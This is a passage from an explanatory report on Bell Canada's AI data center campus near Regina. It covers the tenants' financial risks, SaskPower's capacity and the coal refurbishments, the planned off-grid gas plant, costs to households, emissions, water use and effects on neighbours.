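If the chips lose value quickly, the tenants bear the loss first. CoreWeave writes off its machines over six years. If both tenants did the same, $10 billion of hardware would lose nearly $1.7 billion a year, more than three times Bell's expected revenue from the site. Bell would be exposed when the leases came up for renewal, because a tenant might ask for an expensive refit before agreeing to stay. Each new generation of AI machines has tended to draw more power per rack and need more liquid cooling.

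A tenant could also default. The leases are non-cancellable, but an insolvent company can often get out of such a contract with a court's approval, leaving the landlord to claim damages alongside other creditors. The value of the tenant's computers gives Bell some protection. Lenders who took them over would need a hall with power and cooling to keep them earning money, and paying Bell's rent would cost much less than leaving billions of dollars of chips idle while they looked for another site.

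That protection is weakest in a general slump. If computing prices fell so far that older chips earned less than their electricity and rent cost, the lenders would have little reason to keep them running. Bell would then be looking for new tenants at the same time as other landlords with empty data halls.

BCE could absorb such a loss on the first phase, because the $400 million of expected EBITDA is less than 4 percent of what the group already earns in a year. At full size, on the same terms, the campus would earn $1.6 billion, about 13 percent of the group's total, so a default would be much more serious.

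Bell plans to avoid empty halls in the expansion by building only when a tenant has signed, but the power plants make that harder. A gas plant can run for 30 years or more, probably much longer than a tenant's first lease. If a tenant left the first phase, SaskPower could sell the electricity to someone else. An off-grid plant in the expansion would have no other customer until Bell filled the halls again or SaskPower connected the plant to its grid. Bell could ask a tenant to sign a longer lease or guarantee the plant's costs, but that would make the space harder to lease. This risk weakens the claim that Bell is only a landlord more than any other difference between the first phase and the expansion.

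### Can the tenants pay?

CoreWeave is growing very fast and losing money. In 2025 it had revenue of about US$5.1 billion and a net loss of about US$1.2 billion, roughly what it paid in interest. It ended the year with more than US$66 billion in contracts for future work and planned to spend US$30 billion to US$35 billion on equipment and data centers in 2026. Its rent in Regina is small by comparison, at about $230 million a year if its rate per megawatt is the same as the whole site's.

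CoreWeave's dependence on lenders is a danger. It borrows heavily against its chips and its customers' contracts, and when it sold unsecured bonds in 2025, investors demanded interest of 9 percent or more. If credit for AI projects became scarce, CoreWeave would have trouble buying new machines and replacing old loans, even if its existing customers kept paying. It also relies on a few large customers, and Microsoft alone provided 62 percent of its revenue in 2024.

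Cerebras is smaller and has a shorter record of selling at this scale. In the first half of 2024, one customer, the Abu Dhabi company G42, accounted for 87 percent of its revenue. Its prospects changed in January 2026 with an OpenAI agreement worth more than US$10 billion, and in February investors put in another US$1 billion at a valuation of about US$23 billion. Its share of the rent would be about $270 million a year at the same rate. Cerebras could afford that if it can deliver on the OpenAI contract, but it would have been a very large commitment for the company in 2024.

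Bell's two tenants both have large contracts with OpenAI, which limits the protection Bell gets from having more than one tenant. By September 2025, OpenAI had agreed to buy up to US$22.4 billion of computing from CoreWeave. Bell has not disclosed whose work will run in Regina, but a sharp cutback by OpenAI would hurt both tenants at once.

The tenants also have to pay for the hardware, about $10 billion in the first phase, before they can earn anything from it. Tenants for the expansion would need to raise about $30 billion and would probably borrow much of it, so the cost of credit will affect how much of the 900 MW Bell can lease. BCE has better credit than CoreWeave, but that would help only if Bell began guaranteeing its tenants' purchases or buying computers itself.

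### BCE's case for being a landlord

Bell could have bought the chips and rented out computing directly, as its rival Telus has done on a smaller scale in Rimouski, Quebec. The revenue per megawatt would have been many times higher, but so would the investment. The first phase's hardware alone would have cost $10 billion and increased BCE's debt by a quarter.

BCE told investors at a conference in March that, to maximize returns, it was concentrating on infrastructure instead of owning chips, according to Quartr's *BCE (BCE) 11th Annual Desjardins Conference 2026 summary* (2026). On the August call, Bibic said BCE invests where it has structural advantages, and he named power, networks, artificial intelligence and relationships with business customers. The claims about power and networks are convincing for Regina. Bell found a site beside a substation, secured 300 MW from SaskPower when many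 developers couldn't get a connection, and has a national fiber network, which SaskTel is linking to the site. These advantages are in real estate and telecommunications, so they suit a company that leaves the computing to others.

In return, Bell gives up most of the extra profit it could make if demand for AI keeps growing and computing becomes more expensive. That profit will go to CoreWeave and Cerebras until their leases end.

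On the August call, analysts mostly asked where the next customers would come from. Drew McReynolds of RBC asked for an update on the path to 800 MW, and Tim Casey of BMO asked when and where the new capacity would appear. Bibic said the pipeline of potential customers was very strong but had no new contract to announce. Sebastiano Petti of J.P. Morgan asked about demand from governments and other customers that want Canadian control of their data. Bibic said this demand could add to the plan in the medium term, because such customers take a long time to commit, but BCE did not need it to meet its targets.

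Others worried more about the balance sheet. Aravinda Galappatthige of Canaccord Genuity asked whether BCE would sell more businesses, and Bibic answered by repeating the debt target. In November, 24/7 Wall St. questioned whether the AI spending would pay off before free cash flow shrank further. BCE has a good answer for the first phase, because the heaviest spending should end in 2027 as the rent begins. But the expansion would start another round of spending just as BCE is due to meet its debt target.

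## Where will the electricity come from, and who will pay for it?

SaskPower will supply the first 300 MW from its existing grid, which runs mostly on natural gas and coal. Bell and an unnamed partner would power the 900 MW expansion by burning gas at a separate site. Premier Moe has assured families that they won't pay for the expansion's power, which is mostly right under the plan Bell has described. Whether they will pay for the first phase is harder to judge, because Bell will share power plants and transmission lines with 568,000 other customer accounts, and neither Bell nor SaskPower has published the rate Bell will pay.

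### The grid Bell is joining

At the end of March 2026, SaskPower had 6,191 MW of generating capacity, according to its *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026). It owns 4,495 MW of that and buys most of the rest from private producers under long-term contracts. Demand over the year peaked at 3,825 MW, and customers in the province bought 24.3 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity, or 24.3 million megawatt-hours.

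Gas plants generated 48 percent of the electricity and coal plants 24 percent. Hydro and wind each contributed about 10 percent, imports 7 percent and solar less than 1 percent.

Running at full load all year, the first phase would use 2.6 TWh, about as much as 330,000 typical Saskatchewan households. The full campus would use 10.5 TWh, slightly more than SaskPower sold in 2025-26 to its "power" class of large customers, which includes potash mines, pipelines and pulp mills.

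| | SaskPower, 2025-26 | First phase as a share | Full 1.2 GW as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating capacity | 6,191 MW | 5% | 19% |
| Peak demand | 3,825 MW | 8% | 31% |
| All electricity sold in the province | 24.3 TWh | 11% | 43% |
| Sold to large industrial customers | 10.4 TWh | 25% | 101% |
| Sold to homes | 3.4 TWh | 78% | 313% |

The last column only gives a sense of scale, since Bell plans to keep the expansion off the grid.

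### Does SaskPower have 300 MW to spare?

In March, Moe said the grid had enough power for the data center and would have more as the province moved toward nuclear energy, according to Global News' *Bell Canada to build large data centre outside Regina*. Harrison said Saskatchewan was one of the few provinces with power to spare, CKOM (2026) reported.

Capacity exceeds peak demand by almost 2,400 MW, eight times what Bell needs, but much of that surplus is unreliable. Wind and solar make up 15 percent of capacity, and on a still January evening they can produce almost nothing. Other plants break down. SaskPower's generating units were available 82.4 percent of the time in 2025-26, below its 85 percent target, partly because a turbine blade problem shut down one coal unit for 35 days.

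Without wind and solar, SaskPower has about 5,260 MW. If 82.4 percent of that were available and SaskPower held back its usual operating reserve of 332 MW, about 4,000 MW would be left to meet demand. Last winter's peak plus Bell's 300 MW comes to 4,125 MW, so SaskPower would be short by roughly 125 MW. This is a pessimistic case, because utilities schedule maintenance for milder months and SaskPower can import power from Alberta, Manitoba and North Dakota. Still, the spare capacity is far smaller than 2,400 MW.

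SaskPower is adding supply. It expects to open Aspen, a 370 MW gas plant near Lanigan, by the end of 2027, about when Bell plans to have all four halls running. It has also agreed to buy up to 62 MW from a potash mine at Bethune and up to 125 MW from a group of gas-processing sites. Two new transmission lines to the Southwest Power Pool, a grid in the central United States, should be able to carry up to 650 MW by 2027. But SaskPower will also have another big new customer in BHP's Jansen mine, which Policy Options reported will need about 300 MW at full production.

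Bell is installing its own gas-fired generators at the first phase. *Opportunity Knocks*, a University of Regina policy paper by Longo and Hurlbert, puts their capacity at 300 MW and describes them as backup. The Government of Saskatchewan said in March that the generators would also help meet the site's peak demand. If Bell agreed to run them on the coldest evenings, SaskPower could serve the data center with less of its own capacity. Neither Bell nor SaskPower has said whether their agreement requires this.

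### The coal plants

Bell tells Regina residents that SaskPower will supply the first phase from "existing generating assets", but some of those assets need a great deal of work. When Bell and the province formally announced the project in March, Harrison said it depended on refurbishing units 4 and 5 of Boundary Dam, a coal-fired power station near Estevan, according to Longo and Hurlbert. Harrison also said there would have been no announcement without coal power. Together the two units can produce about 278 MW, close to what Bell will use.

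The two units are part of SaskPower's plan to extend the lives of all seven of its coal-fired units, at an estimated cost of $2.6 billion. The estimate is very early, and SaskPower gives its margin of error as 50 percent below to 100 percent above, so the final cost could be from $1.3 billion to $5.2 billion. In late 2025 the estimate was $900 million, according to Policy Options.

Each unit will take about five years to plan and refurbish, including 12 to 15 months of construction. SaskPower plans to start construction on Boundary Dam 5 in 2027 and on Boundary Dam 6 in 2028. The units presumably have to shut down for much of the construction, so SaskPower will lose some coal capacity for months at a time as Bell's demand climbs.

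The province's main reasons for using coal are energy security and growing demand. It wants coal to serve as a "bridge to nuclear power", a phrase Harrison repeated when SaskPower (2026) released its annual results in June. SaskPower hopes to have its first small reactor running near Estevan by the mid-2030s, and it expects a large one to take 15 to 20 years. Until then, the province wants plants that can run in any weather, and it already has the coal units.

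In Policy Options, the consultant Ben Beveridge argued that the province had started the program partly to support Bell's data center. But Saskatchewan published its coal strategy in October 2025, five months before the Bell announcement, which is a reason not to blame Bell too much. SaskPower also did not mention Bell when it asked for higher rates to help pay for the work. Harrison's remark means that the coal decision made the Bell deal possible, and the province could have made that decision without Bell. Bell's 300 MW is also only about a fifth of the coal fleet's roughly 1,550 MW capacity.

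Bell may have affected the schedule, though. SaskPower has sped up Boundary Dam 4's return to service and moved up work on unit 5, the two units Harrison named. A 300 MW customer that needs power day and night would also make it harder for the province to scale the program back if costs kept rising.

### The power line and the rate

A dedicated high-voltage line will feed the site, separate from the local lines that serve homes. Bell says it will pay its own connection costs and that SaskPower won't need to build a new transmission substation. Beveridge pointed out that SaskPower is building the lines, that SaskEnergy, the provincial gas utility, is building a high-pressure pipeline for the on-site generators, and that neither cost is public.

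These accounts are compatible if Bell reimburses the two utilities. SaskPower spent $230 million connecting new customers of all kinds in 2025-26, but its annual report doesn't show how much of that was for Bell or how much Bell paid back.

Bell's promise also may not cover upgrades to the wider grid. Utilities usually spread the cost of major lines across all customers because everyone uses them. The Government of Saskatchewan's *Transmission Implementation Strategy* lists safety, reliability and growing demand for power among the reasons for strengthening the province's lines. A 300 MW customer adds to that demand, but it would be hard to say which part of a new line was for Bell.

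Beveridge wrote that Saskatchewan normally sells power to large industrial users at a posted rate. Bell may be paying that rate, but the province has not disclosed what Bell pays. From April to June 2026, large industrial users (SaskPower's "power class") paid an average of 8.9 cents per kilowatt-hour, based on the sales in SaskPower's *2026-27 First Quarter Financial Report* (2026). Homes paid almost 21 cents, partly because it costs more to deliver small amounts of power over local lines. At 8.9 cents, the first phase would bring SaskPower about $235 million a year at full load, or 8 percent of its electricity sales in the province.

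Beveridge thinks that is too cheap. He argued that when companies are competing for a limited supply of reliable power, a province should charge what the power is worth to them, and British Columbia now has large projects bid for it. Harrison's description of "a lineup of proponents" hoping to work with the province supports this argument. But a higher price might have sent Bell somewhere else, and Beveridge acknowledged that the alternative might have been no deal.

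### How Bring Your Own Power would work

Under Bring Your Own Power, Bell has to provide its own electricity for the expansion. It must build a gas-fired power station, fuel it, get the electricity to the campus and arrange backup power for breakdowns. Bell has explained the first two steps better than the last two.

Bell and its operating partner would share the cost of the plant, but Bell has not said which of them would own it. Bell may end up with more than one partner or plant. In September, paNOW's *Premier Moe says Sask. families won’t pay* (2026) referred to private power "producers", in the plural.

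At 900 MW, the plant would be more than one and a half times the size of the province's largest existing power station, the 582 MW coal plant at Poplar River.

The plant's gas would come by pipeline, and Bell is working out the route with SaskEnergy and its pipeline subsidiary, TransGas. Longo and Hurlbert noted that Alberta supplies about 90 percent of Saskatchewan's gas. Running at 900 MW all year, the plant would generate 7.9 TWh and burn roughly 55 to 75 million gigajoules of gas, depending on its efficiency. For comparison, all the gas plants that supply SaskPower generated 13 TWh in 2025-26.

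Bell says the plant will be at "a separate Saskatchewan site", so getting its electricity to the data halls will require either a private transmission line or permission to use SaskPower's lines. A private line fits Bell's description of the supply as off-grid, but it would need its own land and permits and could be expensive if the plant is far away. Using SaskPower's lines would be simpler, but the expansion would then depend on the public grid. Bell has not said which it will use.

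Bell also has not explained what would back up the plant, which would need its own spare generators if it stayed off the grid. With 100 MW turbines, for example, it would need 11 of them to keep delivering 900 MW with one broken and another down for maintenance. It would probably also need batteries, which respond faster than a spare turbine can start. Batteries would also help with the sudden swings in demand that can occur when thousands of chips working on the same training job start and stop together.

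Bell could instead pay SaskPower for backup power, but SaskPower would have to build more capacity to back up the full load, which Bring Your Own Power is supposed to avoid. The utility's operating reserve of 332 MW is only a little over a third of the expansion's load, and it already needs that reserve for its other customers.

Turbines are also hard to get. Buyers are waiting upwards of four years, and prices have more than doubled since 2021, according to the Pembina Institute's *Bell AI Fabric expansion is a missed opportunity* (2026). The institute, a Canadian clean-energy think tank, opposes the choice of gas, but the AI boom has caused a turbine shortage well beyond Saskatchewan. With a four-year wait, turbines ordered in early 2027 would arrive in 2031. A partner could move faster if it had already reserved turbines or if it used many small engines, which are easier to buy but usually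 burn more gas per unit of electricity than the best large plants. Harrison has said the power plant will also need an environmental assessment.

### Will families pay?

Moe told reporters in Lloydminster on September 17 that "Saskatchewan families aren't going to pay for" the expansion. If the plant is really off-grid and Bell and its partner pay for the plant and the gas, SaskPower will have no direct cost to pass on. Bell says the first phase won't raise rates either and argues, as Harrison did in March, that the new revenue will help hold them down.

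That can happen because many of a utility's costs, such as interest on its debts and the upkeep of its lines, stay about the same when it sells more power. If a customer pays more than the extra cost of serving it, the surplus covers part of those fixed costs, so everyone else can pay a little less.

From April to June 2026, according to the published accounts, electricity from gas and coal cost SaskPower an average of about 3.7 cents per kilowatt-hour for fuel and purchased power, plus 2.8 cents in carbon charges. At those costs, if Bell pays the industrial average of 8.9 cents, SaskPower would keep about 2.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, or roughly $65 million a year from the first phase.

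Some of that should go toward the coal refurbishment. The $2.6 billion program would cost about $200 million a year over 20 years at 4.5 percent interest, which is close to SaskPower's recent borrowing rate. Bell's share would be about $40 million, based on its 300 MW out of the fleet's 1,550. That leaves a gain of $25 million, enough to save a typical household about $8 a year if SaskPower spread it evenly over every kilowatt-hour it sells. If the refurbishment costs twice as much as planned, which is within SaskPower's margin of error, the gain becomes a loss of about $15 million, or $5 per household.

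Either way, the effect is small, but it would be worse if coal plants generated most of the extra electricity. Coal power cost SaskPower about 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour before carbon charges. A coal plant emits about a tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, and SaskPower pays $110 for each tonne above an allowance. If it had to pay for more than about a third of those emissions, it would lose money on any coal power it sold to Bell, even before paying for the refurbishment. Since Harrison tied the deal to coal, this is a real possibility.

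Residents might get some of that money back. SaskPower's carbon charges now go to the province, which returned $163 million to the utility in 2025-26 but nothing in the following quarter.

Power bills were rising before Bell used any electricity. SaskPower raised rates by an average of 3.9 percent in February 2026 and has applied for another 3.9 percent increase in February 2027. It lost $114 million in 2025-26, mainly because the province told it to stop collecting the federal carbon charge from customers while it still had to pay carbon charges itself. It plans to spend $5.53 billion on major projects from 2026 to 2032, according to CTV News' *Sask. Crown corporations report increased capital spending, rising debt*. By the end of June its net debt was $10.8 billion, or 80 percent of its capital, above its long-term target of 60 to 75 percent. Bell's revenue would help but is far too small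 to solve these problems.

The Pembina Institute says Saskatchewan residents already pay some of the highest electricity rates in Canada. SaskPower says its rates are 12.8 percent below the average for Canadian utilities that also depend mainly on fuel-burning or nuclear plants. Both can be true because SaskPower's comparison excludes provinces with a lot of hydroelectric power, such as Quebec and Manitoba, where electricity is much cheaper.

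Families can also pay through the provincial budget, so the data center could cost the public money even if power bills stay steady. In 2025-26, SaskPower received $187 million from Crown Investments Corporation to keep rates affordable, and another $44 million in the next three months. Aleana Young, the opposition's SaskPower critic, complained that the government was using profits from other Crown corporations to cover the utility's losses. Separately, the legislature approved a package that included $813 million for SaskPower, which Harrison said would go toward coal plants and transmission, according to the Prince Albert Daily Herald's *Sask. government plans to spend additional $1 billion this fiscal year*.

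The expansion could affect household costs even if it never connects to the grid, for example by raising the price of gas. The plant would use 55 million to 75 million gigajoules of gas a year, only 1 to 2 percent of Alberta's production and probably too little to move prices much. But Meta and other companies also want to run data centers on Alberta gas, and British Columbia's export terminals draw on the same gas basin. A lasting increase of $1 per gigajoule would add roughly $100 million a year to SaskPower's costs once its current contracts and hedges ran out. That is more than 3 percent of its electricity sales, nearly as much as one of its recent rate increases. Households that heat with gas would also pay more for heating.

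The expansion's pipeline is another possible cost. Bell says it will cover its own utility connections, but it has not said whether it would pay for the pipeline up front or through charges over many years. If it paid over time and closed the data center early, SaskEnergy's other customers could have to pay the rest unless Bell had guaranteed it.

If Bell lost its tenants, the province might also face pressure to connect the power plant to the grid and buy its output. That could be a good deal for SaskPower if it needed the capacity and could set the price, but it could amount to a bailout if SaskPower didn't need the power. Longo and Hurlbert asked who would pay if future climate rules forced gas plants to close or convert. They suggested that Bell invest in clean generation or agree by contract to cover those costs. No such agreement is public for either phase. One would be especially useful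 for the coal units, because SaskPower owns them and its customers would otherwise pay.

The Pembina Institute warned that Meta's data center in Alberta could add up to $460 to household energy bills. That estimate doesn't apply well to Saskatchewan, because the institute blamed Alberta's policy on connecting data centers to the grid, and Bell's expansion is supposed to stay off the grid. Alberta also has a competitive power market, in which a large new buyer can raise the price for everyone, while Saskatchewan sets its rates through a public utility. The comparison would be more relevant if Bell later asked for a grid connection or backup service.

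### Would a private plant weaken SaskPower?

By law, SaskPower has the exclusive right to supply and distribute electricity in Saskatchewan, except in Saskatoon and Swift Current, where it sells power wholesale to the cities. A private company needs SaskPower's consent to do the same. Robert (2026), who writes a newsletter on Saskatchewan politics, argued in *The AI Data Centre-Driven Privatization of SaskPower Is Underway* that Bell's plan would quietly break with this system. Private companies already own power plants in the province, but they sell their power to SaskPower. Bell's would be the first private plant to serve a private customer directly, he wrote.

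Robert also objected that the government had acted without new legislation or an independent regulator. Alberta put its similar policy into a formal regulation on June 9, 2026, according to Bennett Jones' *Alberta's BYOG Framework* (2026), but Saskatchewan's is still a policy that ministers can change or waive.

The province argues that private generation protects the public system. Blakes' *Shaping Data Centre Development* describes the policy's aim as having data center companies provide their own power so that SaskPower keeps its capacity for other customers and for exports. Saskatchewan already uses private generation, with independent producers providing about a quarter of SaskPower's capacity.

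"Privatization" is too strong a word if it means selling public assets, because SaskPower would keep all its plants, lines and customers. But it would miss out on about $700 million a year in new revenue, the value of 900 MW at the average industrial rate of 8.9 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is equal to nearly a quarter of its current electricity sales. To earn it, SaskPower would have to build the plant itself for perhaps $3 billion to $6 billion, when its debt is already above target and Bell's tenants might leave. It is reasonable to let Bell and its partner take that risk.

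The bigger threat to SaskPower is that other industrial customers, such as potash companies, could ask for the same right to buy directly from a private plant. Large industrial customers provide 31 percent of its electricity revenue in the province. If some of them left the grid, the remaining customers would have to cover SaskPower's fixed costs, including the refurbished coal units. The province could limit that risk by allowing private supply only for new data centers. Robert noted that the law lets SaskPower set whatever terms it considers advisable, so it could also attach conditions to its consent for Bell's plant, such as a ban on selling to anyone else and a full charge for any backup power.

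## What would it do to emissions, water and its neighbors?

At full size, the campus would cause roughly 4 to 5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year, most of it from the expansion's gas plant. The data halls would use little water because Bell has chosen a cooling system that saves water but uses more electricity. The gas plant could use far more water than the halls, depending on its design, which Bell has not made public. People living nearby would mostly notice the fans, the lights, the traffic and the loss of farmland.

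### The emissions, step by step

The expansion's 900 MW plant would generate 7.9 million megawatt-hours a year at full output, or 7.1 million at a more realistic 90 percent.

Emissions per megawatt-hour depend on the type of gas plant. A combined-cycle plant uses the hot exhaust from a gas turbine to make steam for a second turbine. It emits about 0.37 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, which is the federal carbon-pricing benchmark for gas-fired electricity. A simple-cycle turbine lets that heat escape and emits up to about 0.55 tonnes, the limit the federal government set in 2018 for new turbines of up to 150 MW. Both figures are consistent with the plants' fuel use, since burning a gigajoule of gas releases about 50 kilograms of carbon dioxide and the two types need roughly 7.4 and 11 gigajoules per megawatt-hour, respectively.

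Multiplying 7.1 million megawatt-hours by those rates gives 2.6 to 3.9 million tonnes a year. Combined-cycle plants are cheaper to run around the clock, but the turbine shortage may lead Bell's partner to use smaller, less efficient units, so the expansion's emissions could fall anywhere in that range.

SaskPower will supply the first phase with electricity that emits an average of around 0.45 tonnes of greenhouse gases per megawatt-hour, though this varies with the season. On February 26, 2026, coal supplied 28 percent of SaskPower's electricity, according to The Narwhal. Coal power emits about one tonne per megawatt-hour, so that share would put the average at about 0.5 tonnes. At 90 percent use, the first phase would account for 1.1 to 1.2 million tonnes a year.

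That average may understate the first phase's emissions. SaskPower already uses all the wind and solar power it can get, so it will meet Bell's demand mostly by running gas and coal plants more.

| | Electricity per year | Tonnes of CO2 per MWh | CO2 per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase, SaskPower's average mix | 2.4 million MWh | 0.45–0.50 | 1.1–1.2 million tonnes |
| First phase, if gas plants supply it all | 2.4 million MWh | 0.37–0.55 | 0.9–1.3 million tonnes |
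| First phase, if coal plants supply it all | 2.4 million MWh | 1.0 | 2.4 million tonnes |
| Expansion | 7.1 million MWh | 0.37–0.55 | 2.6–3.9 million tonnes |

Saskatchewan limits its power sector's emissions to 29.4 million tonnes over 2025 and 2026 combined, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada-Saskatchewan equivalency agreement regarding greenhouse gas emissions from electricity producers, 2025* (2025). The expansion would add emissions equal to 18 to 27 percent of one year's share of that limit. The sector's actual emissions are probably lower than the limit, at about 12 million tonnes a year judging by SaskPower's fuel mix. From that level, the expansion would raise emissions by 22 to 33 percent.

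Saskatchewan emits roughly 75 million tonnes a year, and the expansion would add 3.5 to 5 percent, or two to three tonnes per resident. The province typically ranks first or second among the provinces in emissions per person, The Logic reported.

These estimates leave out methane leaks from wells and pipelines. Methane is the main component of natural gas and traps much more heat than carbon dioxide. If 1 percent of the gas leaked before reaching the plant, the warming effect over a century would be about a tenth larger. But the tenants would probably rent space elsewhere if Bell didn't build, so the global increase in emissions would be smaller than the provincial one. The difference would depend on whether they went to a province with hydroelectric power or to another gas-fired site in Alberta or Texas.

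### Gas or something cleaner

David Pickup, director of electricity at the Pembina Institute, said Saskatchewan has some of Canada's strongest wind and solar resources and that Bell's plan wastes the chance to use them. He also said the gas plant falls short of the federal principles for responsible data centers, which Bell signed. The institute prefers a "Bring Your Own New Clean Energy" rule, under which a data center has to add enough clean generation to match its demand. It said Massachusetts, Ireland, Germany and Spain are developing such rules, and cited projects in Texas and Minnesota that pair data centers with wind and solar.

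Matching the expansion's 7.1 million megawatt-hours a year with wind power would take about 2,000 MW of turbines, assuming they averaged 40 percent of their maximum output. That is more than twice SaskPower's current wind and solar capacity combined.

The main argument for gas is that the wind sometimes stops. *Saskatchewan’s coal industry receives a stay of execution*, a Your West Central column that favors coal, reports that SaskPower had seven days in January 2024 with periods of almost no wind power. Supplying 900 MW through one windless day would take 21,600 megawatt-hours of battery storage, and a cold spell can last longer than a day.

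This is a good reason to build a gas plant, but a weaker one for running it all the time. Bell could also buy wind and solar power and burn gas only when they fell short. If wind and solar supplied half the electricity, emissions would fall by 1.3 to 2 million tonnes a year. But Bell's partner would have to pay for two sets of equipment to save on fuel that, at $3 per gigajoule, costs only $22 to $33 per megawatt-hour of electricity, probably less than new wind power. A carbon price of $95 on every tonne would add $35 to $52 per megawatt-hour to the cost of gas power, making wind much more competitive.

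The other arguments for gas are less convincing than they were a few years ago. Gas plants used to be quick to build, but turbines now take years to arrive. Most of the gas comes from Alberta, so the supply is more regional than local. But federal policy does favor gas. The national electricity strategy that Prime Minister Carney released in May 2026 describes a "strategic role" for it (Grandy, 2026, *Experts say Sask.'s coal power plan not compatible with national strategy*).

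Gas emits about half as much per megawatt-hour as the coal that will help power the first phase, and it may cost less. According to *Coal Extension Will Cost Saskatchewan 2x as Much as Renewables* (Crouch, 2026), a Pembina report found that keeping the coal plants would cost the province twice as much as renewables.

### What the carbon rules require

Under current rules, the gas plant might pay nothing for its emissions. Canadian provinces can run their own carbon-pricing systems for industry, but the federal government can impose its system, known as the backstop, on any province that doesn't meet the federal standard. Saskatchewan's system charges facilities only for emissions above a set amount per unit of output. The province paused that charge in April 2025 but still requires facilities to report their emissions, according to Chambers and Partners' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026).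 At the same time, it removed the carbon charge from SaskPower bills, according to Clark's Crossing Gazette's *Sask first province to be carbon tax free* (2025), although the utility still pays carbon charges.

The federal government has let this stand. In May 2026, only Manitoba, Prince Edward Island, Yukon and Nunavut were under the federal carbon price backstop, according to paNOW's *Feds didn’t push carbon price backstop in Alberta in show of co-operation* (2026). That month the government also lowered the prices it expects provinces to charge. The new schedule is $95 a tonne in 2026, $100 in 2027, $115 in 2030 and $130 in 2035, according to ICAP's *Canada publishes new carbon price trajectory* (2026).

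Bell's partner would owe $250 million to $370 million a year if it had to pay $95 on every tonne. With a free allowance of 0.37 tonnes per megawatt-hour, an efficient plant would owe nothing and a simple-cycle plant would owe about $120 million. The rules could change well before the plant opens. The federal government said in May it would publish a new standard for provincial systems later in 2026, and in October a working group of federal, provincial and territorial officials first met to discuss linking their carbon markets, according to Environment and Climate Change Canada's *Federal, provincial, and territorial governments launch working group to boost cooperation* (2026).

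The federal Clean Electricity Regulations will separately limit emissions from power plants starting in 2035. They don't ban gas, but a plant that runs most of the time would have to capture much of its carbon dioxide. For 900 MW, the limit in the 2024 version is about 500,000 tonnes a year before any credits, a fifth or less of what the expansion would emit. CP24's *New national electricity strategy mentions coal once as Sask. pushes towards revival* (2026) reported that the May strategy promised gas plants more flexibility.

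But the 2024 version covers only plants connected to a grid that follows North American reliability standards, so a fully off-grid plant would appear to be exempt. If Bell later connected the plant to SaskPower for backup, the limits could apply, which gives Bell another reason to keep it off the grid.

Federal rules require coal plants without carbon capture to close by the end of 2029, according to The Narwhal. An order in the Canada Gazette (2025) suspended those rules in Saskatchewan because the province had agreed to reach an equivalent result through its own. That agreement expires on December 31, 2026, just as Bell's first halls are opening. Unless the two governments renew it, the 2029 deadline will again apply to plants SaskPower is paying to refurbish.

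### How the cooling works

Moe compared the cooling system to a car radiator, paNOW reported. Outdoors, fans blow air across the pipes of the sealed loop, and the cooled fluid goes back inside to collect more heat. None of the fluid evaporates, and Bell will truck it in and fill the system once.

Bell calls the coolant in Regina a "technical fluid." It describes the fluid for a proposed data center at Upper Nicola in British Columbia as highly purified water with a corrosion inhibitor and non-toxic glycol, which is an antifreeze. The Regina mixture is probably similar, since outdoor pipes there have to survive winter nights of -30°C or colder.

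Many data centers cool themselves by evaporating water in towers. Each liter that evaporates removes about 0.7 kilowatt-hours of heat. Removing all the first phase's heat this way would take about 3.5 billion liters a year, and the full campus would need about 14 billion. Other operators are also moving to sealed systems. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about our datacenters* describes new designs that use them to reduce water consumption, and *Closed-loop cooling in Oracle AI data centers* (Grizzel, 2026) presents them as a way to address towns' worries about their water supply.

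But blowing air over pipes takes more electricity than evaporating water, especially on hot afternoons. Bell's target of 1.3 for power usage effectiveness is better than the industry average, but the most efficient large operators, many of which evaporate water, report about 1.1. At 1.1, the full campus could do the same computing with about 1,015 MW instead of 1,200. That would prevent at least half a million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year at the gas plant's emission rates. Cooling explains only part of the gap between 1.3 and 1.1, and Regina's long winters may help Bell beat its target. Bell's choice of air cooling is reasonable in a province prone to drought.

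### Less water than a hockey rink?

Moe said the data center would use less water than a hockey rink or a golf course, but gave no figures. Bell says the center's washrooms and kitchens will use about as much as an office of 130 people. At 50 liters per person per working day, that is about 1.6 million liters a year.

An ice resurfacer typically puts down about 500 liters of water per pass. Eight passes a day for seven months would use about 840,000 liters, roughly half of what the data center would use. But a busy arena also has showers, toilets and a canteen, so it could well use more than the data center in total. The golf course comparison is safer, because an irrigated 18-hole course can use tens of millions of liters in a season.

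Bell's figure of 130 people probably describes the first phase. The company expects 280 to 500 operations jobs at full size, which by the same method would mean 3.5 million to 6 million liters of water a year. That is several times the amount needed for the ice, but still much less than a golf course uses.

Moe's comparison leaves out the power plants. A combined-cycle gas plant with a wet cooling tower evaporates around 750 liters per megawatt-hour. A plant of this kind for the expansion would evaporate more than 5 billion liters a year, as much as dozens of golf courses use. With air cooling, the same plant might use only about 50 million liters, roughly as much as one course, and simple-cycle turbines also need very little. Bell has promised to use no municipal water to cool the data halls, but it has made no similar public promise for the plant. The coal and gas plants that supply the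 first phase also use water, perhaps 1 billion to 2 billion liters a year for Bell's share.

Near the campus, the risks to water are leaks and runoff. Bell says it won't draw from the aquifer or discharge into it, and that it is monitoring groundwater at neighboring wells. Standing Buffalo Dakota First Nation wants the technical reports behind those assurances (Bamhour, 2026, *Sask. First Nation says Bell AI data centre answers fall short*). Rain runs off roofs and pavement faster than off a field. Bell is working on a regional drainage plan with neighbors, the municipality and the province's Water Security Agency.

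### Noise, light, air and farmland

The sealed cooling system could make noise a bigger problem, because it needs a lot of fans. The fans and transformers would run day and night, and backup generators would sometimes add to the noise. Bell plans to use quiet equipment, sound enclosures and setbacks as well as the earth banks. The banks are less than half as tall as the buildings, so they will do little to block noise from any fans on the roofs. Bell's page for Regina residents gives no decibel limit.

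Outdoor lights will point downward, and the March plan also included rows of trees as a screen, according to iPhone in Canada's *Bell to Build $1.7 Billion AI Data Centre in Saskatchewan*.

Doug McKell, who owns land nearby, told a radio host that Bell had tested water, air quality, light and noise before the site opened, and had promised to discuss further tests for the expansion. Neighbors will be able to compare the finished site with these results, which will be most useful if Bell publishes them in full. So far Bell has said only that it will monitor groundwater against "published baselines".

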